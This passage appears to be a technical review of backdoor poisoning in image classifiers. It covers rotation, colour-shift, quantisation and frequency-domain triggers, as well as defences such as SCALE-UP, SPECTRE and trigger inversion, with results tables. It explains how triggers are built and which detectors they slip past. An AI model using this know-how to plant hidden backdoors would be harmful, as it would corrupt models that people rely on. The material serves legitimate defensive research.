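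The test was easier than inspecting a real training set. Participants had been told what to look for, and the set included the unaltered version of every altered image. Half of the images were altered, whereas poisoned images are usually rare in real training data. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are warped and that inspectors make errors at the rates measured in 2021. They would flag about 61 warped images and 1,723 clean ones, so only one in 29 flagged images would be poisoned. For the overlay, it would be one in 11. Inspectors might become more cautious if they rarely found anything, and they would soon notice a repeated cartoon, but not a slightly bent road sign.

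The share of altered images that people miss also depends on how readily they call an image altered, since someone who called every image genuine would miss them all. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) avoids this problem by showing people one poisoned and four clean images and asking them to pick the poisoned one. Guessing gives a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time, and the study's 20 participants did no better against the trigger the paper proposes.

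### Turning and sliding the picture

Nguyen and Tran considered simpler transformations, such as rotation, but rejected them because cameras produce them naturally. A picture rotated by the attacker could look exactly like an ordinary photograph taken at an angle, so the ordinary photograph could also set off the backdoor. But two groups tried such triggers in 2022.

In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that nearly all stop signs stand upright, so a sign turned by 45 degrees is rare in training data. Their attacker supplies data but does not control training or know the network's design. They report high success rates with angles of 15, 30, 45 and 90 degrees and with poisoning rates from 0.01 to 5 per cent. They chose rotation because an object's angle stays much the same as a camera moves towards it, while its size in the picture changes.

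Rotating a digital image normally leaves black triangles in the corners, which could themselves become the trigger. Wu and colleagues avoided this by rotating a larger picture and then cropping it to size. They also rotated a real stop sign, and attacked object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. In one version of the attack, the detector labelled a rotated bottle "person", and in another it failed to detect the rotated object.

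Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, used a rotation of 16 degrees or a shift of six pixels to the right as the trigger. They applied it to 5 per cent of the training images and relabelled those images as the target class. To make the network learn the exact movement, they gave the remaining images smaller random rotations or shifts and kept their correct labels, much as Nguyen and Tran had done with extra warps.

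| Trigger | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: attack success (%) | Road signs: clean accuracy (%) | Road signs: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.26 | – | 97.51 | – |
| Overlay | 91.62 | 84.40 | 97.53 | 85.39 |
| Warp | 91.04 | 96.81 | 97.02 | 67.66 |
| Rotation | 90.35 | 99.70 | 97.32 | 99.97 |
| Shift | 91.74 | 99.66 | 96.77 | 99.92 |

Xu and colleagues describe their attack as poison-only, but their 5 per cent poisoning rate counts only the relabelled images. The attacker must also rotate or shift all the other training images. This requires control of the whole dataset, such as by publishing it, so someone who can only add a few images to a collection could not carry out the attack. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they filled the corners or strips left empty, so the filled areas may have contributed to the digital results.

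Their experiment with real road signs avoids that problem. They photographed signs with an iPhone at several angles, and the model labelled every sign at the trigger angle as a 30 speed limit and the others correctly. In the digital tests, however, angles close to 16 degrees also set off the backdoor fairly often. This supports Nguyen and Tran's objection, since a sign bent about that much by the wind might trigger it by accident. Rotation is also easy to see and escapes suspicion only because people expect some photographs to be crooked, and a false label would still look wrong.

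### The same colour shift everywhere

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, left every pixel in place and changed its colour:

p′ = p + t

Here p holds the three numbers that describe a pixel's colour, and t holds three fixed amounts the attacker adds to them. The main experiments used numbers that represent brightness separately from colour, rather than red, green and blue values.

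A large colour shift is easy for a model to learn but makes the picture look odd. Jiang and colleagues automated the search for a compromise. They trained a substitute network briefly with each candidate shift, preferred shifts that the network learned quickly, and penalised any that took the images too far from the originals by signal-to-noise ratio, SSIM or LPIPS. The attacker needed no control over training. With 5 per cent of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 97.55 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 98.16 per cent of ImageNet images. Clean accuracy fell from 90.05 to 89.77 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 71.67 to 69.11 per cent on ImageNet.

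Because photographs vary widely in brightness and tint, a statistical test on raw pixels should have trouble finding a colour shift. In the researchers' own experiments, spectral signatures could not separate 500 shifted images from 5,000 clean ones, and the backdoored model's Neural Cleanse score was close to a clean model's. STRIP also failed, because blending a shifted image with an ordinary one weakens the shift.

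People may also accept an odd tint as the effect of the lighting or the camera if they cannot compare the image with the original. Jiang and colleagues base this argument on sample images rather than a test on people. Coloured filters can also work in the physical world. *Kaleidoscope* reports a success rate above 84 per cent with them there, under different lighting and from different camera angles.

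### Fewer shades of each colour

BppAttack, the trigger that people could not distinguish in the 2022 test, relies on the eye's poor sensitivity to small differences in shade. Wang and colleagues round every colour value to one of a smaller number of evenly spaced levels:

T(x) = round(x / (2ᵐ − 1) × (2ᵈ − 1)) / (2ᵈ − 1) × (2ᵐ − 1)

where m is the original number of binary digits per value and d is the new number. With m at 8 and d at 5, their usual setting, there are 32 levels instead of 256, about 8.2 steps apart. A value of 100 becomes about 98.7, and rounding alone never moves a value by more than about 4.1 steps. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 41 dB, compared with 34 dB for the faint global trigger in the first section's worked example.

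Rounding can leave visible bands in a smooth area such as a sky, where a gradual change becomes a series of steps. Wang and colleagues hide the bands by dithering, an old printing and display technique. The program passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, which keeps the average colour of a small area nearly correct and turns the bands into a fine grain.

Such a small change is hard for a network to learn through ordinary training. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls training. They add training images with other small changes that push the network towards the target class, and the network learns not to treat these changes as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 99.91 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 94.54 per cent, compared with 94.88 per cent for an ordinary model.

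Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model that had learned the same trigger by ordinary training, but not in one trained with the extra images. Nguyen and Tran had found the same with their warp. In both attacks, the trigger alone did not evade Neural Cleanse, so an attacker who could only poison the data would lose important protection against detection.

The trigger also leaves a trace in the file that people cannot see but a program could find by counting the distinct colour values. Without further processing, every value in a poisoned image belongs to the same small set of levels, whereas an ordinary photograph uses many values in between. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a check of colour depth could detect their attack.

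### Flipping or shrinking the input first

Li, Zhai and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) that a patch in the corner often fails if it moves by only two or three pixels. To exploit this weakness as a defence, the model's owner flips each image left to right before classifying it, or shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background. A cat is still recognisable after these changes, but the trigger no longer matches what the network learned.

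Flipping or shrinking the image requires neither the training data nor the model's weights, and takes almost no time. On one CIFAR-10 network, flipping cut a patch trigger's success rate from 100 to 0.8 per cent and clean accuracy from 94.1 to 93.6 per cent. Shrinking by four pixels cut the success rate to 1.5 per cent and clean accuracy to 91.4 per cent. Flipping had no effect on a trigger that looks the same in a mirror, which still succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time. Shrinking reduced that to 4.8 per cent.

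Li and colleagues also report good results against a "blended" attack, but its trigger was a translucent 3 × 3 square, not a whole-image overlay. Their evidence on global triggers comes from another experiment, which used a faint pattern across the whole image, computed to mislead an ordinary network. Flipping the image cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 0.7 per cent, and shrinking the image cut it to 6.2 per cent. A repair based on Neural Cleanse left it at 100 per cent.

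Jiang and colleagues later tested the defence on a wider range of global triggers, shrinking the images by two pixels. They also tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Trigger | No defence | Shrink and pad | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.98 | 75.20 | 41.56 |
| Overlay | 96.03 | 17.25 | 16.72 |
| Warp | 96.14 | 57.13 | 13.05 |
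| Reflections | 92.47 | 93.51 | 44.57 |
| Colour shift | 97.55 | 93.61 | 96.89 |

An overlay depends on having the right pattern in the right place, so shrinking disrupts it. A uniform colour shift has no position or fine detail to lose, so it survives both shrinking and compression. For these five models, shrinking also lowered accuracy on clean images by 3 to 4 percentage points, and compression lowered it by 7 to 9.

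Results for the same trigger vary widely between studies. Li and colleagues found that shrinking the image by two pixels reduced a patch's success rate to between 15 and 23 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Compression hardly affected reflections on road signs in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but it halved the success of reflections in Jiang and colleagues' tests. The warp did badly under compression in those tests, yet it still worked when Nguyen and Tran used a phone camera. This may be because a phone compresses a large photograph, and much of the damage averages out when the program reduces it to 32 × 32 pixels.

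An attacker who expects these defences can prepare for them. Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, and the patch then succeeded every time, even when images were flipped or shrunk at test time. The defence began to work again only when the defender shrank the images further than the attacker had in training. These runs favoured the attacker because a quarter of the training set was poisoned.

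The same preparation helps physical attacks, because moving a camera also changes a trigger's position and size. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a patch prepared this way worked when printed pictures were photographed from near and far, while an ordinary patch failed.

Moving the image can be a defence against backdoors, but rotation and shift attacks use the movement itself as the trigger. An owner might respond by training the network on randomly rotated images, so that a tilted sign is no longer unusual. Wu and colleagues found that this protected against trigger angles within the range used in training, but sometimes made the network more vulnerable to angles outside it. Training on every possible angle could also lower accuracy on ordinary images.

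Random colour changes did little against the patches that Li and colleagues tested, and they are unreliable even against a colour trigger. When Jiang and colleagues randomly shifted the colours of each incoming image, the attack's success rate fell sharply in some runs and stayed high in others. The defence worked only when the random shift was in the opposite direction to the attacker's. When they trained the model with random changes of hue and saturation, the attack still succeeded 91.09 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. In a longer version of the paper, published in 2025, Jiang, Li and colleagues propose reducing the colour depth, or turning each image grey and then recolouring it. Recolouring should remove a tint more thoroughly than a random shift does, but the classifier then receives colours predicted by another program.

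## 2021–2024: Traces in the frequency spectrum and in the model's answers

An image can be described mathematically as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Some triggers that people overlook are obvious when a program measures the strength of each wave. Researchers built a detector on this idea in 2021, and attackers turned to triggers made of slower waves. Other defenders tested whether the model's answers change when they repair the model or brighten the picture.

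### A row of four pixels

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, converts brightness values into wave strengths. For a row of N pixels with values gₓ, the strength at frequency k is

D_k = w_k Σₓ gₓ cos[π(x + ½)k / N]

where x runs from 0 to N − 1, w₀ is √(1/N) and every other w is √(2/N). Frequency 0 measures overall brightness, and the highest frequency mostly measures differences between neighbours. For a whole image, the program transforms every row and then every column of the result.

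| Row | Pixel values | Frequency 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 230 | −22.3 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Bright pixel pasted in | 100, 110, 255, 130 | 297.5 | −58.8 | −67.5 | 86.6 |
| Faint noise added | 95, 115, 115, 135 | 230 | −26.1 | 0 | −10.8 |
| Shrunk, then enlarged | 105, 105, 125, 125 | 230 | −18.5 | 0 | 7.7 |

The smooth row has almost no strength at the highest frequency. A pasted pixel creates a sudden jump, which adds strength at every frequency. Noise of only five steps leaves the overall brightness unchanged but makes the highest frequency nearly seven times as strong. The last row comes from shrinking the smooth row to two pixels and repeating each, which turns its steady slope into a sudden jump.

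Resampling can add high frequencies, but the averaging in a warp can also remove them. If the pixels in a row alternate between 5 steps too bright and 5 steps too dark, averaging each pixel with the next cancels these errors.

With these weights, the transform preserves Euclidean distance, so a trigger is as large in the spectrum as in the pixels. But photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so a small addition at high frequencies is easier to notice in the spectrum. A defender can look for it there without knowing the attacker's pattern, whereas the directional test for the 2017 overlay required knowing it.

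### A detector that reads the spectrum

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the average frequency spectra of clean and triggered images for eight triggers, including patches, the Hello Kitty overlay, two faint computed patterns and facial features drawn by an image generator. All eight added strong high frequencies.

The researchers attribute this partly to sharp edges and, for the overlay, to mixing two unrelated images, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more. The second explanation suits an overlaid cartoon with hard outlines better than an overlaid photograph. If two unrelated photographs have similar spectra, blending them at an opacity of 0.2 reduces the energy at each frequency to about 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of its usual value.

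To train a detector, Zeng and colleagues made altered copies of clean images by adding random white rectangles, coloured blocks, noise, shadows or a faint second image. They transformed both sets of images and trained a neural network to tell them apart. The defender needs clean images similar to those under inspection, but doesn't need access to the suspect model.

These are the percentages of triggered images that the detector found. The last row follows from the accuracy figures.

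| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | German road signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.50 | 92.55 | 96.94 |
| Square tuned to the network | 99.82 | 99.94 | 100 |
| Watermark tuned to the network | 99.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Natural image | 99.61 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 96.30 | 99.43 | 100 |
| Faint pattern, limited by Euclidean distance | 99.99 | 100 | – |
| Pattern limited to few pixels | 100 | 99.94 | – |
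| Generated facial features | – | – | 100 |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 2.3 | 12.1 | about 1.4 |

The transform greatly improved detection. Without it, a detector working on raw CIFAR-10 pixels found only 30.9 per cent of the overlaid images and 1.4 per cent of those with the white square.

Half of the test images carried a trigger. If only 500 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had the overlay, a detector with the same error rates would find about 482 of them and wrongly flag about 1,140 clean ones. A defender with plenty of data could discard every flagged image, but couldn't conclude from a flag that an image was poisoned.

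None of the test triggers appeared in the detector's training data, but a random white rectangle is much like a white square and a faint second image is much like an overlay, so this was a mild test of unfamiliar triggers. The detector performed worse when the dataset changed. After training on CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged about 63 per cent of clean German road signs. Further training based on 100 clean road signs brought most of its accuracy figures to around 90 per cent, but its detection rate for the overlay fell from 96.18 to 45.67 per cent.

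*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the frequency detector on a warp. It reported AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 0.891 for a patch but 0.461 for the warp. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it scored 0.428 for the warp. The detector was therefore slightly more likely to give the higher suspicion score to a clean image than to a warped one, perhaps because averaging neighbouring pixels had smoothed the warped images.

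### Triggers without high frequencies

An attacker can also build the trigger in the spectrum, by changing the strength of a few waves and converting the result back into an image. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) points out that such a trigger covers the whole image, because each wave runs across all of it. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) selects frequencies to which the model is sensitive. Low or middle frequencies avoid the excess that Zeng and colleagues looked for, but a carelessly chosen change can still leave a mark in the spectrum. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) therefore penalises differences in the spectrum while searching for a trigger.

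Another approach borrows from a second image. The Fourier transform, a close relative of the cosine transform, describes each wave by its amplitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its peaks fall). The attacker mixes the amplitudes,

A_new = (1 − α)A_x + αA_k

and keeps the phases of the original photograph x. This is the overlay formula applied to wave strengths instead of pixels. Phases largely determine where outlines appear, so the photograph keeps its own objects and takes on some of the contrast and texture of the second image, k. There is no ghostly second picture for an inspector to notice.

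Zeng and colleagues tested triggers with no high frequencies. Smoothing existing patterns gave weak backdoors, with an average success rate of 75.54 per cent on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell to 76.29 per cent. A smooth pattern computed using a trained network succeeded 97.25 per cent of the time, with clean accuracy of 84.54 per cent, about one point below the ordinary model's. The attacker had poisoned a tenth of the training set.

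The detector needed retraining to detect smooth triggers. After retraining on one simply smoothed pattern, it classified 95.67 per cent of images with that pattern correctly but failed on other smooth triggers. Retraining on the computed pattern helped more, with 82.49 per cent accuracy on that pattern and detection of 89.37 per cent of images with other smoothed patterns it had not seen. Rejecting the flagged test images lowered the strongest smooth trigger's success rate to 19.72 per cent.

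A different defence, which learns to recognise backdoored models from examples, scored 0.078 against models with the smooth trigger. This is far worse than guessing, because the defence nearly always rated backdoored models as cleaner than clean ones. Including smooth triggers in its examples raised the score to 0.694. Low-frequency triggers have since become a routine test for new defences. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses one as part of a set of seven attacks from BackdoorBench, a shared collection for comparing defences.

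### Searching for a trigger with a repaired copy

A defender who has the model but not the training data can use trigger inversion, as in Neural Cleanse, which looks for unusually small patches and so can miss large triggers such as reflections. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) also point out in *Pick your Poison* that even a clean model has patterns that fool it, so the search may find a pattern shaped like an aeroplane instead of the attacker's trigger.

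Their version first repairs a copy of the suspect model. Using trusted images, it changes how the copy represents each class while keeping its weights close to the original's and its accuracy nearly the same. For each class c, it then searches for a pattern P that minimises

L(f(x + P), c) + L(f*(x + P), y)

where f is the suspect model, f* is the repaired copy and y is the correct label. The pattern must fool the first model but not the second. A pattern that exploits an ordinary weakness should fool both, since the two models are so similar, whereas one that exploits the backdoor should work only before the repair.

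The scores below are AUROCs for telling backdoored models from clean ones. The "adaptive" attacks leave the correct label on some of the triggered images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: attack success (%) | CIFAR-10: detection | ImageNet: attack success (%) | ImageNet: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 0.76 | 97 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive patch | 100 | 0.73 | 75 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive overlay | 94 | 0.65 | 56 | 0.95 |
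| Reflections | 38 | 0.70 | 74 | 1.00 |
| Warp | 29 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Computed pattern, correct labels | 98 | 0.68 | 46 | 0.55 |

The ImageNet results for overlays and reflections are surprising because the method searches for one fixed pattern, while a reflection differs from image to image. Lukas and Kerschbaum suggest that a backdoor makes the model generally more sensitive to changes that lead towards the target class, so the search can succeed without finding the real trigger. However, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe such tools as effective against reusable patches but weak against triggers that vary with the image.

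On CIFAR-10, however, the method detects backdoors only weakly. A score of 0.65 means that it ranks a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one about two times in three. The ImageNet figures may also be less certain than they look. In the experiments with patches, training took so much computation that the researchers used only three ImageNet models per setting, compared with 20 for CIFAR-10. The warp results are weak evidence of how the method would perform against a strong warping attack, since the attack tested kept the labels correct and seldom worked.

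The number of poisoned images also mattered. On CIFAR-10, five images with a patch gave a 69 per cent success rate and a detection score of 0.56, barely above guessing. With twenty images, these rose to 99 per cent and 0.80.

The defender needs the model's weights and some trusted, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, repair with 500 images cut the success rate of all six attacks to 4 per cent or less and lowered accuracy by no more than two points. On ImageNet, repair needed 2.5 per cent of the training data. An attacker who could edit the model's weights directly did much better than one who could only poison data, and could plant a backdoor that was hard to detect and remove.

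### Trigger inversion at low poisoning rates

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested several model detectors under harder conditions, using the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. A class such as "aeroplane" may look suspicious just because its natural features are distinctive, so they proposed penalising the search for using those features. Whatever still pushes the model towards the class is then more likely to be a backdoor.

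These are percentages of correct results on CIFAR-10, from ten models of each kind with five runs per model. For a backdoored model, a result counted as correct only if the detector also identified the target class. The MMBD detector searches for any input, natural or not, that makes the model as confident as possible in one class.

| Detector | Clean images needed per class | Clean models | Blended pattern | Warp | Fewer shades |
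|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 72 | 82 | 26 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse with penalty | 10 | 70 | 100 | 54 | 18 |
| MMBD | 0 | 86 | 98 | 90 | 0 |
| MMBD with penalty | 10 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 36 |

The blended pattern follows Neural Cleanse's masked formula and need not cover the whole image, so the results for the warp and the reduced shades are a better guide to global triggers. Models could learn both from poisoned data here, and the detectors mostly missed the reduced shades. When the attacker used the warp to make a model mistake only one class for another, no detector was right more than 24 per cent of the time, and the one that reached 24 per cent had classified every clean model as backdoored. Yang and colleagues report much better detection of warps at higher poisoning rates, but they did not test the repaired-copy method.

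The older method, Neural Cleanse, also raises false alarms. On 40 classes from Tiny ImageNet, it flagged clean models as backdoored 90 per cent of the time.

### Does the answer survive brightening?

SCALE-UP, the method that Guo, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires much less access. The defender multiplies every pixel value in an image by several numbers, cuts off anything above the maximum, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. The score, called scaled prediction consistency, is

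SPC(x) = (number of multipliers n for which C(n · x) = C(x)) / (number of multipliers tried)

where C(x) is the label the model gives. A cat that the model calls a cat at normal brightness may become a "ship" or a "frog" when most of the picture turns white. A triggered image tends to keep the target label, because strengthening a trigger rarely weakens it. The defender can't strengthen the trigger alone without knowing where it is, but multiplying the whole image strengthens it along with everything else.

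SCALE-UP needs only the model's labels, so a customer can run it on a model hosted on someone else's server. It scored 0.918 for the warp on CIFAR-10 and 0.943 on Tiny ImageNet, while STRIP, which blends each input with other pictures, scored 0.475 and 0.501. Having 100 clean images per class raised SCALE-UP's scores slightly. The paper also includes a proof that the target label survives scaling, but the proof treats the network as a simpler kind of model and assumes nearly as many poisoned images as clean ones, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

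An attacker who controlled training could teach the model to drop the target label when the image got brighter. This reduced SCALE-UP's score for a patch to 0.467, but a little random noise in the input was then enough to disrupt the backdoor.

### Finding poisoned training images by the same test

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to training data in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* and found that it did not work for overlays. The original score was 0.503 for an overlay on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. The cause is the cut-off at maximum brightness. Suppose an overlay makes one point 0.30 and its neighbour 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling them gives 0.60 and 0.70, which widens the difference, but multiplying them by five makes both 1 and erases the pattern. Dark clean images have the opposite problem, since their subject can stay recognisable even after strong brightening.

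Pal and colleagues therefore darken the image slightly and apply a mask that keeps only the parts where the trigger has most effect. The defender knows neither the mask nor which images are poisoned, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Score every training image, adding a point for each multiplier that leaves the prediction unchanged and subtracting one for each that changes it.
2. Treat images with a positive average as poisoned.
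3. Find a small mask that keeps the predictions for those images as stable as possible under scaling.
4. Score all the images again with the new mask, and repeat.

The defender needs the suspect training set and a model trained on it, but no clean images and no estimate of how much is poisoned. The cut-off between clean and poisoned is always zero. In these experiments, 10 per cent of the data carried the trigger:

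| Dataset and trigger | AUROC, original test | AUROC, new test | Poisoned images found (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | Attack success after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 0.503 | 0.953 | 99.9 | 10.4 | 3.85 |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 0.726 | 0.933 | 87.9 | 11.3 | 32.94 |
| Tiny ImageNet, overlay | 0.712 | 0.993 | 97.9 | 0.6 | 32.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet, warp | 0.991 | 0.998 | 100 | 0.5 | – |
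| ImageNet (200 classes), overlay | 0.632 | 0.984 | 93.5 | 0.3 | 89.29 |

The last column is much less reassuring than the others. On the 200 ImageNet classes, the filter found 93.5 per cent of the overlaid images, yet a model trained on the remaining images still had a working backdoor. The overlaid images it missed, about 0.65 per cent of the original training set, were evidently enough. For the warp on CIFAR-10, the average of 32.94 per cent and its spread over three runs are consistent with one run in which the backdoor survived almost intact and two in which it vanished. Discarding a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images also reduced accuracy from about 88 to 79 per cent.

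STRIP did better on overlays in the same comparison, scoring 0.996 on CIFAR-10, but it needs clean images to set its threshold. The new test failed most clearly on DFST, an attack that restyles the whole picture. The test scored 0.575 there, so brightening does not expose every global trigger.

### Uneven classes

All these experiments on poisoned training data used classes of similar size. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated such tests on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was much larger than the other nine. The attacker added a trigger to images from the small classes and relabeled them as the large class.

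They also proposed a related test. RPP adds random noise to an image several times and measures how far the model's probabilities move:

ΔP(x) = average of max_c |p_c(x) − p_c(x + noise)|

where p_c is the probability of class c. Poisoned images usually move less. The defender needs these probabilities, a model trained on the suspect data and about 100 clean images for setting the threshold.

Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned images found, then the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged:

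| Size of large class | Test | Overlay | Stripes | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the others | SCALE-UP | 75.7 / 28.4 | 99.0 / 40.1 | 85.4 / 21.1 |
| 2 times | Pal and colleagues | 90.7 / 20.4 | 80.1 / 38.9 | 89.8 / 9.6 |
| 2 times | RPP | 89.5 / 9.3 | 93.0 / 4.7 | 90.6 / 8.8 |
| 100 times | SCALE-UP | 52.0 / 41.8 | 48.9 / 10.8 | 50.1 / 24.6 |
| 100 times | Pal and colleagues | 36.1 / 9.5 | 40.8 / 9.4 | 50.2 / 16.7 |
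| 100 times | RPP | 79.9 / 16.3 | 73.9 / 12.9 | 70.3 / 24.9 |

With a mild imbalance, both brightening tests still found most of the poison but also flagged many clean images. They did much worse with a severe imbalance. A model that has seen one class far more often than the rest tends to predict that class, so clean images can also keep the same label when brightened. The method of Pal and colleagues must also find a good mask from very few poisoned images, which is difficult. RPP did better, but at the 100-fold imbalance it still missed a fifth of the overlays and three-tenths of the warps.

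## 2022–2026: Whether poisoned and clean images separate inside the model

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all search a trained network's features for a group of poisoned images that stands apart from the clean ones, so they fail if no such group forms. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, examined how reliably such a group forms when the attacker can only poison data.

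### Six attacks and four filters

Qi and colleagues planted six existing backdoors in CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images for each, and measured the separation with the silhouette score. For one image, let a be its average distance in feature space from the rest of its own group (clean or poisoned), and b its average distance from the other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If an image lies an average of 4 units from its own group and 6 from the other group, its score is (6 − 4) / 6 = 0.33. The average over all the images is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they mix. It can be negative if images tend to lie nearer to the other group than to their own. Calculating the score requires knowing which images are poisoned, so a high score shows that two groups exist but not that a defender could find them.

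The last four columns give the percentage of poisoned images that each filter removed:

| Trigger | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Patch for one class of image only | 0.29 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Different faint noise for each image | 0.39 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100 |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 0.40 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
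| Different visible pattern for each image | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary patch | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |

Images poisoned with the plain overlay from 2017 separated least from clean ones, even though several later attacks are reputed to be stealthier. Activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the overlay's poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed about half, and a model retrained on the remaining data still gave the target label to 58.6 per cent of triggered images. SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisoned images, which cut the attack success rate from 89.0 to 5.7 per cent.

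Each figure is an average of three runs, so a value near 33 or 67 probably means the filter worked in one or two runs and failed in the rest. The figures are also biased in the filters' favor, because Qi and colleagues trained the networks both with and without random flips and crops of the images and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

The share of poisoned examples removed does not reliably predict whether the backdoor survives. Spectral signatures removed 63.5 per cent of the images with faint noise and 62.9 per cent of those with class-specific patches, but after retraining, the noise attack succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time and the patch attack 96.4 per cent. Le and colleagues later found the same problem with computer code.

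Two of the filters missed the overlay partly because so few images carried it. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images to 300, activation clustering removed 85.3 per cent of them and SCAn removed 94.7 per cent. This fits the theory behind spectral signatures, in which poisoned images contribute more to the variance of a class as their share of that class grows. But an attacker can't hide an ordinary overlay from every filter just by poisoning fewer images. With only 50 poisoned images, the backdoor succeeded 69.7 per cent of the time. SPECTRE still removed 84.0 per cent of those images, which reduced the success rate to 8.7 per cent.

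The ranking of the filters also changed with the data. On German road signs, activation clustering removed 84.8 per cent of the overlaid images, while SPECTRE removed none. On a set of larger photographs, with random noise as the overlay, SPECTRE removed all of the overlaid images and activation clustering removed none. SPECTRE may have failed on the road signs because it cleaned the wrong class. Qi and colleagues let it clean only the class with the highest outlier score, and the road-sign classes differ greatly in size.

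Qi and colleagues also tried the warp, the stripes and the reflections as poison-only attacks. All three needed 2 per cent of the training set to be poisoned, over six times as much as the overlay, before the backdoor worked reasonably well. In two-dimensional maps of the features, all three attacks' poisoned images were clearly separate from the clean ones.

### Correctly labelled images with the trigger

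Poisoned and clean images often separate inside the model, but not always. Qi and colleagues adapted the overlay attack by adding images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, like Tang and colleagues' cover images. The mislabelled images then lay closer to the clean ones, with a silhouette score of 0.11, and the defence SPECTRE removed 6.9 per cent of them instead of 96.4 per cent.

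Reducing the separation weakens the backdoor. The adapted overlay succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for the plain one, and reducing the separation further lowered the success rate again. The concealment also becomes less effective as the amount of poison increases. With 1,000 mislabelled images, the filters found many more of them. Qi and colleagues explain that with so many examples of the same pattern, the network learns a strong response to it despite the correctly labelled images.

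Some filters still partly worked at the lower rate. Spectral signatures removed 59.3 per cent of the mislabelled images with a different network design, VGG-16, and 43.0 per cent on road signs. Even in the main experiment, Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned to fit the best dividing line.

Defences that do not look for a separate group of poisoned images lost less effectiveness. Neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains a suspect model to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean images. It reduced the adapted overlay's success rate to 9.5 per cent and the plain overlay's to 4.9 per cent, but in both cases accuracy on clean images fell from about 92 to 81 per cent.

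### When the attacker runs the training

An attacker who controls training can rewrite the loss function, and so has more direct ways to hide a backdoor. Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA* (2021), used this control to make the trigger as faint as possible. A second network, g, computes different noise for each picture:

T(x) = x + g(x), where no value in g(x) is larger than ε

The two networks learn in turn. The noise network learns to make the classifier choose the target label, and the classifier learns to give that label to the noisy images while still labelling clean ones correctly. In the experiments, ε was little more than one brightness step out of 255. The attack's success rate rounded to 100 per cent on all four datasets. In a repeat of Nguyen and Tran's test with 40 people, participants missed 60.8 per cent of the altered images and called 40.0 per cent of the originals altered.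 They got 50.4 per cent of all answers wrong, about what guessing would produce.

LIRA limits how much the pixels change but does not penalize separation between poisoned and clean images in feature space. Doan and colleagues argue that such a small change to the image should make little difference to the features, but this does not follow, because the features have to change enough to alter the label. They support their argument with heat maps of the parts of each image that most affected the decision, which look almost the same with and without the trigger. They tested LIRA against Neural Cleanse and STRIP but not against the filters that examine features.

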